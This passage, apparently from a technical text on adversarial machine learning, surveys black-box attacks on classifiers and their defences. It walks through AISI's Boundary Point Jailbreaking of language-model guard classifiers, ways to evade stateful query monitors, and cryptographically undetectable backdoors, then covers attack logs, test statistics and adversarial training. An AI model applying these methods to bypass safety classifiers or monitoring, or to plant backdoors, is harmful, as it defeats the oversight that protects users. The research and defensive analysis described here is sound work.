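Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already classifies as the attacker wants, such as a photograph of something else, and gradually moves it towards the original. At each step, the attack makes a random change that keeps the image the same distance from the original. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the attack tries a small move towards the original. When far fewer than half of the random changes succeed, it takes shorter steps. In one example, the attack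 started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and, after about 10,000 queries, produced an image that people would recognise as a tiger cat but the model still classified as a Dalmatian.

The final changes were about as small as those found by attacks that could read the whole model, but finding them took many more queries. On one network, the search needed about 1.2 million queries per image to fully settle, and far fewer if the attacker only needed changes too small to notice. The attack uses no gradients, so it also beat defensive distillation, an earlier defence that had only masked them. Brendel and colleagues then used it to fool two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, although most of the changes were larger than on the research models and some were slightly visible.

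Later attacks need far fewer queries. One of them, RayS, changes every pixel by the same amount and searches only for which pixels to raise and which to lower. It flips whole blocks of pixels at a time and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that RayS needed a median of 328 queries to find a change of 8/255 per pixel on ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues reduce the number further by choosing the first direction from statistics of the image, which takes no queries.

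### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Yes-or-no answers are harder to use against a strong guard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful requests to a language model. The classifier blocks almost every attempt, so the attacker can't tell whether the latest change helped.

The spam filter that blocks messages scoring above 2.5 has the same property. If a message scores 3.5 and the sender adds a word worth −0.8, the score falls to 2.7 and the filter still blocks it, just as it would if the word were useless. If the sender adds the same word to a message that scores 3.0, the score falls to 2.2 and the message passes, while a useless word would leave it blocked. The sender can therefore learn which words are worth keeping by testing them on messages close to the threshold.

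The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used this idea to build an automated attack, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026). The attack searches for a prefix, which is text placed before a harmful question to make the classifier judge the question harmless. The only feedback it uses is whether the classifier flagged each input. It begins with versions of the question partly replaced by random characters and restores more of the text as the prefix improves. At each stage, it selects versions that only some of its current prefixes get past the classifier, because these versions reveal small improvements. This selection made the search about five times faster than gradually increasing the difficulty alone. Trying prefixes at random failed even against basic classifiers.

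AISI ran the attack against two deployed systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. It then tested the prefixes on biological misuse questions that the search had not used. The scores below measure how much of the specific technical detail in a marking scheme the answers contained, so they are not attack success rates.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input classifier |
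|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Queries used in the search | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | about $330 | about $210 |

The average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0 per cent without the prefix and 68 per cent with the prefix and some basic prompting. AISI describes the prefixes as universal jailbreaks because they worked on unseen questions. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its system. OpenAI said the same of its classifier, referring to automated attacks that do not start from human-written examples.

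The prices leave out most of the effort. AISI took months to develop the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The prefix defeats only the classifier, so AISI used a separate jailbreak, found by hand, to stop the main model from refusing. Constitutional Classifiers were meant to resist attackers with less skill and smaller budgets than AISI. AISI has withheld the attack texts, the code and some details of the algorithm, which limits how far outsiders can check the results. Both companies have since developed measures against this particular attack.

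AISI also worked from accounts that were exempt from banning. The accompanying research paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, acknowledges that the search sets off a relatively large number of flags, and AISI says repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. At these prices a query costs a small fraction of a cent, so detection is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

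### What secrecy costs the attacker

The main argument for keeping a classifier secret is that attackers then have to test their inputs on the defender's own system, where every query takes time and leaves a record. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test a million inputs without anyone knowing.

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong cost by counting all queries equally. They propose

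cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the classifier marks as bad, c₀ the basic price of a query and c_flagged the extra cost of being flagged, such as having to replace a suspended account. One well-known attack, HopSkipJump, typically used 1,752 queries in their tests, of which 953 were flagged. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs the attacker a dollar, the queries come to $1.75 and the flags to $953. Half or more of the queries were flagged in every attack they examined.

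An attacker can trigger fewer refusals by making more queries. Halving the interval between an accepted picture and a refused one 20 times takes 20 queries and produces about ten refusals if the two answers are equally common. The attacker could instead start from the accepted picture and move towards the refused one in steps of a thousandth of the distance. At the first refusal, they go back one step and continue in steps of a millionth of the original distance until the second refusal. This takes up to 2,000 queries but produces only two refusals.

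Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks along these lines and cut the number of flagged queries by factors of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS cut flags by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries as the original. It also beat a commercial detector of sexual images, with 2.2 times fewer flags. Other attacks improved less because they spend most of their queries checking whether a new direction works, and those checks can't be made stealthier in the same way. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged queries. Secrecy therefore does make attacks harder, provided the defender acts on the flags. RayS normally sets off 244 flags, and cutting that by a factor of 2.5 still leaves about 98.

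A transfer attack requires few queries to the target, because an attacker with their own training data or a similar public model can prepare everything offline and then send a single input.

### Watching for a series of queries

A defender can also look for signs of the attacker's search. Its queries tend to resemble one another, since each is a small variation on the last, whereas ordinary users mostly send unrelated pictures. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built the first defence based on this observation. It stores each account's recent queries and measures each new query's average distance from the 50 most similar ones. If that distance is too small, the defender closes the account. A neural network compares the images by content, so rotating or brightening a picture does not make it look new. The researchers set the threshold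 so that 0.1 per cent of ordinary images would raise an alarm.

The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time, but it set off 288 alarms on average, and an attack that estimates gradients set off 6,377. The attacker would lose an account with each alarm. Both attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, close to the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with "query blinding", disguising each query with a random rotation, shift or change of brightness. The disguised gradient-estimating attacks still set off at least a hundred alarms on average. The defence cannot detect transfer attacks prepared offline, so Chen and colleagues proposed combining it with training against such attacks.

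Closing accounts works only if new ones are hard to get. *Blacklight* (2020) also looks for similar queries, but it compares each new query with those from all users and rejects close matches. Standard attacks on it had a success rate of 0 per cent, and disguising the queries barely helped.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) broke Blacklight and three similar defences by exploiting their rejections. An attacker learns from each rejection that two queries were too close together. The attacker can use a binary search to find the smallest spacing that the detector usually lets through, then continue the attack at that spacing. If a query is still rejected, the attacker draws another. Against each defence, on every dataset tested, at least one of the adapted attacks succeeded on 99 per cent of images or more.

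The extra queries would have cost from under $1 to about $18 per image at commercial prices. On small images, one attack needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. Withholding the model's confidence scores still helped the defender somewhat. On larger photographs protected by Blacklight, the four attacks that used only the model's decisions succeeded on 38 to 93 per cent of images, while the best attack that used scores succeeded on all of them.

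Keeping the detector's existence secret would not have helped much, because the attacker doesn't need to know in advance whether a detector is running or which one it is. The attacker can find out by sending the same picture repeatedly until it is rejected, then sending it once from a second account. If it is rejected there too, the detector pools its records across users. If not, the attacker can spread the search over several accounts. Newer attacks needed only 2 to 21 accounts per image against the 2019 defence, mainly because they used fewer queries.

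Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased false alarms from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of ordinary images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63 per cent of the time. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analysed the trade-off between detection and false alarms mathematically and derived upper limits on the detection rates of a general class of such defences. Feng and colleagues also considered giving suspected attackers random answers instead of rejections, but an attacker might recognise the pattern, and an honest user who sent the same picture twice could get a wrong answer.

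Defenders responded by examining the structure of the whole search. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) link each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack then forms a tree in which clusters of test queries alternate with steps forward, while ordinary queries form loose, irregular groups. They report that Feng's attack succeeded 4.08 per cent of the time against this method, compared with 77.63 per cent against Blacklight, and that the method raised false alarms on only 0.04 per cent of queries. But the two adaptive strategies they tested came from work on earlier detectors, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows of the tree and plans queries to break it up.

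Liu and colleagues (2026) report that Blacklight, an older defence, detected none of their attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes another attack that evaded Blacklight, and warns that detectors based on similarity may flag harmless series such as stills from a security camera. It also describes a detector that instead counts the queries from each account for which the model's two most likely answers are almost tied. Attacks that search along the decision boundary produce many such queries, though an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

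For language models, AISI recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A search as long as the one in Boundary Point Jailbreaking produces many queries that such monitoring could detect. If half of its 660,000 queries were flagged and the company closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. An attacker on images has to repeat the search for every picture, but a prefix that works on unseen questions can be reused without another search, by the attacker or anyone they share it with, until the company blocks it.

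## Why defenders do not see the attacks that succeed

A long search like AISI's produces a series of flagged queries, but a successful attempt leaves much less evidence. When spam gets past a filter, the filter stores it with the ordinary mail, and nothing in the log identifies it as spam. The list of blocked messages contains only failed attacks and some legitimate mail blocked by mistake, so a defender who treats it as a sample of all attacks will misjudge the threat.

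### What the log leaves out

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a filter in a month. Of these, 950 use old methods, and the filter catches 98 per cent of them. The other 50 use a new method, and it catches 10 per cent of those.

| | Attacks | Caught | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| New method | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 936 | 64 |
| Share using the new method | 5% | 0.5% | 70% |

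An analyst who ranks threats by how often they appear in the log would put the new method near the bottom, although it accounts for most of the attacks that got through. Statisticians call this selection bias. If a share q of attacks is new, and the filter catches a share c_new of the new attacks and c_old of the old ones, the new method's share of the log is

q × c_new / (q × c_new + (1 − q) × c_old).

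This share shrinks as c_new falls, so a method looks rarer when the filter catches it less often, and a method the filter never catches does not appear at all.

The log can also mislead about trends. Suppose attackers switch to the new method for half of their 1,000 attacks the next month. The filter now blocks 540 attacks instead of 936, and 460 get through instead of 64. A manager who watches only the number of blocked attacks would see a fall of 42 per cent and might think the attackers were giving up.

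Retraining the filter on its own decisions makes this worse, because 45 of the 50 new attacks in the first month would enter the training data as examples of legitimate mail.

The owner could instead have people read a random sample of the messages that passed. If 100,000 legitimate messages passed in the first month along with the 64 attacks, a sample of 1,000 would contain 0.64 attacks on average, and slightly more than half of such samples would contain none. A sample would need about 15,600 messages to contain ten attacks on average, and the readers would still have to recognise them.

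Victims can alert defenders to some of the attacks they missed. People complain about spam, so the owner of a spam filter eventually hears about some of what it let through. With a jailbreak, the attacker may be the only person who sees the harmful answer, and has no reason to report it. The victim of a prompt injection might notice a deleted file but never learn that the assistant sent a copy of another file to a stranger.

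### Who gains from keeping quiet

An attacker with a working method usually has reason to hide it. If each use has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the defender, who then closes the hole, the method lasts for 100 uses on average. An attacker who shares it with nine others who use it equally often gets about ten of those uses instead of all 100. Selling the method can make up for the loss, and some people share for other reasons. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of practitioners, quotes one who had watched users try different comments against spam and abuse filters and pass on what they learned to help others get through.

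Researchers have the opposite incentive, because they get credit for publishing attacks. Much of the public record therefore consists of methods that interest researchers, which may differ from those criminals use.

Companies that suffer attacks don't say much either. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compiled a database of just 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and newly collected cases. The published accounts often lacked crucial information about the company and its system, so they could not investigate the attackers' motives thoroughly. In *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents*, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2025) argue that existing reporting schemes, designed for conventional security or for AI accidents, miss what is specific to attacks on AI. They propose a common format that organisations could use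 to share such cases.

Red teams, the people who attack a system on behalf of its owner or a government, also withhold much of their evidence, as AISI did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They have good reason to, because anyone can use a published jailbreak, but other defenders cannot learn from evidence they never see. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) says that outsiders find it hard to tell how secure models are. Social media posts make jailbreaking look easy, some company papers make it look hard, and academic results are mixed.

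### What a clean test can show

Testers who attack a system before its release avoid one problem with logs, because they know about every attempt they make, including those that work. If none of them works, however, the result supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts without success. If the true success rate per attempt is p, the probability of this result is

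(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

That probability is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, and lower when p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. (In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.)

An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 95 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test has not ruled out the possibility that an attacker who tries as often as the testers did is almost sure to get in. To keep the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts to 1 per cent, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials with no successful attack.

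The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 attempts are rewordings of 20 ideas, and all versions of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to one with 20 trials. The limit then rises from 0.3 per cent to about 14 per cent.

The limit also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. Many tests use known attacks from logs and publications, so they leave out whatever those sources missed. The static evaluations that made the language-model defences look strong had this problem. Suppose the 1,000 clean trials in the calculation all used old methods. If 5 per cent of real attacks use a new method that always works, the overall success rate could be as high as 5.3 per cent, and an attacker who knows the new method will use it every time.

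Whether testers find a jailbreak can depend on how long they try. In an example from Davies, AISI's team broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. If the team had stopped after six hours, it would have reported no successful jailbreak of the second model. In another comparison, the team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model on requests related to biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests, so failing to find a jailbreak for one kind of request may be weak evidence about another. As of December 2025, the team had broken every model it had tried.

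### Tampering that inspection cannot find

A buyer who doubts the tests might inspect the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, inspection can also miss a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few final digits, such as those of the amount requested. The company sells this service to applicants.

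Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model h, which answers either +1 or −1, and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input x slightly, giving an input x′ for which h(x′) = −h(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h from a model that an honest company would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The detector may have black-box or white-box access.

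In one of their two main constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues add a digital signature check to an existing classifier. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged. The company triggers the backdoor by writing a valid signature into the low-order digits of an input. No matter how many tests the bank runs, it would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

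The other construction works on a simple network whose hidden units use random numbers that stay fixed during training. The network computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers that unit i multiplies with the input, bᵢ is a random shift, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution, but the dishonest trainer uses a distribution that looks normal and has a hidden regularity, which makes every cosine move by almost exactly half a cycle when the secret key is added to x. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and therefore of the whole sum. For example, suppose two units have weights 1 and 2 and cosines −0.8 and 0.3. The sum is −0.2, and the model refuses the loan. Adding the key changes the cosines to 0.8 and −0.3, so the sum becomes +0.2 and the model approves the loan.

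| | Signature check | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Networks with one layer of fixed random features |
| What a detector can find by querying | Nothing | Nothing |
| What a detector can find by reading the model | Possibly the checking routine, but no input that triggers it | Nothing |
| What someone can do after seeing an input before and after alteration | Nothing new | Trigger the backdoor on any input |
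| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |

In the second construction, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the company followed the method would therefore help the bank only if the proof also covered where those numbers came from.

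The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that anyone has planted one. Developers of modern networks normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor in the random numbers could survive that. The signature backdoor can survive further training by the buyer, because they prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and gradient-based training no longer changes it.

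A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One option is to supply the random numbers used in training and demand a proof that the training was done correctly. This would take the trainer considerably more computation than training alone, and it wouldn't help a buyer who relies on the trainer to design the method. Another option is to average the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This cancels the effect of alterations to the input that are much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger alteration.

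Attackers who can only poison the training data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted solely through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit the argument. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When it was a much harder cryptographic rule, both stayed at chance.

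The proof does not contradict the 2022 result, because Goldwasser's attacker controls the model's construction or its random numbers. The proof also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that the defender can't get these examples by reading the model's weights, so a defender who has never noticed the attack still can't carry out the reconstruction.

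### Surveys and incident records

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that attackers outside research use the methods common in research papers. They found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 pages that the model could not classify confidently went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks that still worked.

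This is good evidence that simple tricks can beat a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the experts saw only pages for which the detector's output was uncertain. An attacker who can compute gradients can aim for an input that the detector accepts with high confidence, and such a page would not have been among the 9,000. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker designed it. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They acknowledge that proving a negative is difficult and call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples.

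Other researchers still cite this lack of evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, treats it as a reason not to spend much on defences against gradient attacks. It cites Apruzzese's work and adds no new search. The paper plausibly suggests that such attacks might be rare because outsiders cannot read a deployed detector's gradients and the detector was not designed to answer their queries. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical, but these need no probing, so they would also leave no trail of test queries.

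Surveys ask the defenders directly. Of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions were much less clear:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other conventional attacks, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
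| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Even the five that fitted were not all clearly attacks. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. In a clearer case, of poisoning, workers who feared that automation would take their jobs had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Another practitioner found that one overrepresented family of malware had made a new model worse than the last. This resembled poisoning, but the practitioner traced it to a badly configured filter.

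The survey shows that some attacks happen and that practitioners often can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault. It can't show how common attacks are, because someone whose system had been fooled without their knowledge would have answered no. Any rate is also hard to interpret because of how Grosse and colleagues recruited participants. They began with their own contacts and then approached online communities, including one for a toolkit on adversarial robustness, which may have drawn in people unusually alert to attacks. Nine people declined because they felt they knew too little, had not encountered the problem or did not find it relevant, and another declined because of confidentiality.

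Organisations that had experienced circumventions also had more protective measures, such as incident response plans. Grosse and colleagues suggest that exposure leads organisations to add protection. The link could also run the other way, since an organisation with a response plan is more likely to notice an incident. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models.

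### The laboratories' threat reports

Companies that run language models can see far more misuse than surveys reveal, and some now regularly publish reports on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. These reports are strong evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, and they show how the people involved worked, but they cannot show what share of misuse the company catches.

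The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that only one involved the Fable or Mythos-class models. The safeguards on those models may have worked better, fewer of the people involved may have been able to use them, or their misuse may have been harder to spot. The list of disrupted cases is consistent with all three explanations.

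Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate their operations rather than in technical skill. Automated safeguards or investigations had found all 832 accounts, so the conclusion may not hold for actors who escaped both. Anthropic then updated its detectors to look for the behaviour it had found. That should help against similar actors, but it could also focus attention further on the kind of misuse the company already catches.

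Outside information can reduce this bias. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. Cases the company learns about only from outsiders are the most useful for finding gaps in its detection, because its own tools missed them.

No single company sees a whole operation, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could read those prompts, but any resulting videos would have been in another company's records.

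### What defenders can still learn

Crude attacks give some reason for optimism, because a log of old methods is useful if most attackers reuse them. The filter in the example stopped 936 of 1,000 attacks, and whether the other 64 matter depends on the harm each can do. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common in practice.

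Attackers also have trouble seeing what the defender does. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese's cases, has four layers, and an attack must pass all of them. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so the attacker receives little feedback and may not know that a learned model was involved. According to the researchers, only a small portion of malicious activity gets through. But that estimate has the same weakness as the log, because Facebook can count only the successes it later discovers.

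Large-scale probing does leave traces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. It had linked them to more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. The case shows that a company can find a campaign of this size, but also that a well-funded attacker can obtain 24,000 accounts, about seven times as many as AISI's search would need if the company closed an account after every 100 flags.

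A skilled attacker may send far fewer queries, which gives defenders less to notice. The winners of a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past hidden detectors relied on their knowledge of phishing and needed only 320 queries.

A defender who sees the successful attacks can learn a lot from them. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with internet censorship, where the defender is the censor. The censor uses a classifier to identify the application behind an encrypted connection from the size, direction and timing of its first 30 packets. The evader tries to make traffic from a blocked application look like traffic from a particular permitted one, and can only enlarge or delay packets.

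In each round, the evader trained a new disguising system against the current classifier. The censor then received the disguised traffic, labelled with its true source, added a sample of it to the original training data, and trained a new classifier. Before any retraining, 82.4 per cent of the disguised connections passed for the intended application. After each of four rounds of retraining, that share fell, to 62.8, 52.4, 46.8 and 43.5 per cent. Two older methods of disguise started at around 60 per cent and ended at around 17 per cent.

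The censor improved in every round, which supports the view that defenders can catch up when they see what attackers do. But the gains shrank from 19.6 percentage points to 3.3. If each further gain were about six-tenths of the one before, the success rate would level off just under 40 per cent, though this extrapolates from only four rounds. The censor also kept only the latest round's disguised traffic for training, and one that kept the disguised traffic from every round might do better.

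The censor also did better when Wu and colleagues let its classifier examine more packets (the first 100). The original 82.4 per cent fell to 26.1 per cent, and the classifier remained about as accurate on normal traffic. However, the evader still changed only the first 30 packets, so the test does not show how well this defence would work against someone who disguised the rest too.

In the experiment, the disguising system had access to all 30 packets before changing any of them, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to process each packet without access to the next, its average success rate fell to 33.2 per cent on the same data and 5.6 per cent on traffic from mobile phones, even before the censor retrained.

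It also gave the censor the correct label for every disguised connection in its sample, including those that had fooled the classifier. Real defenders rarely get such labels. After the first retraining, the classifier still failed to identify the true source of 72.5 per cent of the disguised connections. A censor that could learn only from the connections it recognised would have had just over a quarter of them to study, and those would not have included any that had fooled it.

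## Building robustness into the model: adversarial training and certificates

The censor in Wu's experiment improved because it received the disguised traffic that had fooled it. Defenders who train their own model can produce such examples without waiting for an attacker, by attacking the model while it is still learning and training it on the attacks that succeed. This is adversarial training, the method behind the two claims of robustness that held up when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested defences from ICLR 2018. Some defenders also look for a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer.

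### Training on the worst input found

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the aim as a formula. The trainer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ in S.

This is the worst-case loss from the earlier formula for robustness, with the model's parameters θ and the attacker's change δ written out. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as any change of up to 8 levels to each colour value on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the maximum.

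Training alternates between an inner search, which attacks the model, and an outer update. For each image in a batch, the search runs the usual gradient attack from a random starting point within the limit, and after each step it moves any value that has passed the limit back to the limit. Suppose a value of 100 may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If brightening raises the loss each time and the step is 2 levels, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the search moves back to 108. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per image in their main experiment on photographs.

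The outer update then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, using the correct labels. Training repeats the search on the next batch, against the updated model.

The update treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst image changes whenever the model does, so it might not lower the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth enough and the search has found the true maximum, the slope at that maximum is also a slope of the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, and the search finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested the search by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended in many places but at very similar losses. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack, but conceded that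 a much worse input might exist where the search rarely goes.

### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

The spam filter shows why the search has to be repeated. Suppose "meeting" and "invoice" each lower a message's score by 0.8. The defender retrains the filter on spam padded with "meeting" until that word no longer lowers the score, so the sender switches to "invoice". A defender who searched in every round for the word that currently lowers the score most would find "invoice" next, then other words, until no ordinary word lowered the score much.

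The search also has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues tried training on a cheaper attack that makes the whole permitted change in a single step. They generated these attacks afresh against the current model, but a one-step attack produces such a narrow range of altered images that the network learned to recognise them. With a limit of 8 levels, the resulting networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness against PGD. (With a smaller limit the two attacks find similar images, and one-step training works reasonably well.)

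The network's size also matters, because a decision boundary that keeps a margin around every image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to give every image the same label.

A large adversarially trained network did better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images and 45.8 per cent under the strongest attack in the study, a 20-step search with full access to the network. It got 64.2 per cent right when the attacker could only practise on a separately trained copy. With ordinary training, the same design correctly classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered images. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the adversarially trained network got 89.3 per cent right when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale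 from 0 to 1.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, retests published models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On its CIFAR-10 list, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The table gives the best result from each year in which a newly published model set a record.

| Year | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
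| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary model on the same list gets 94.78 per cent of unaltered images right and none under attack. The model that set the 2024 record still held it in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, also ranks that model first. AutoAttack, keeping its changes within the limit, fails to fool the model on about 79 per cent of the images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Accuracy under attack rose by about 22 percentage points in the three years to 2020 but by only 8 in the next four.

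The 2017 entry is the model from Mądry and colleagues. They measured its accuracy under attack at 45.8 per cent, and nearly nine years later the leaderboard lists it at 44.04 per cent. Attackers have had the method and the code all that time, so this is about the best evidence of durable robustness in the field, although the model withstands attack on fewer than half of the images.

Additions to adversarial training have held up less well. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a design can do well on it by masking its gradients. MeanSparse is the 2024 record-holder with an added operation that suppresses small variations inside the network. It scored 75.28 per cent, which would have put it in first place, but an attack using the substitute-gradient method of Athalye and colleagues cut its score to 73.10, slightly below that of the original model. Another entry, an existing robust network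 with an added component based on differential equations, scored 71.28 per cent. Testers then prepared attacks on the original network and used them on the modified one, which cut its score to 64.20. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, asks researchers to submit adaptive attacks for this reason, and the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

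Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The record-holder misclassifies about 6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while the best ordinary models misclassify almost none. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and still found the robust ones substantially less accurate, so differences in architecture do not explain the gap.

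### Where more computing stops helping

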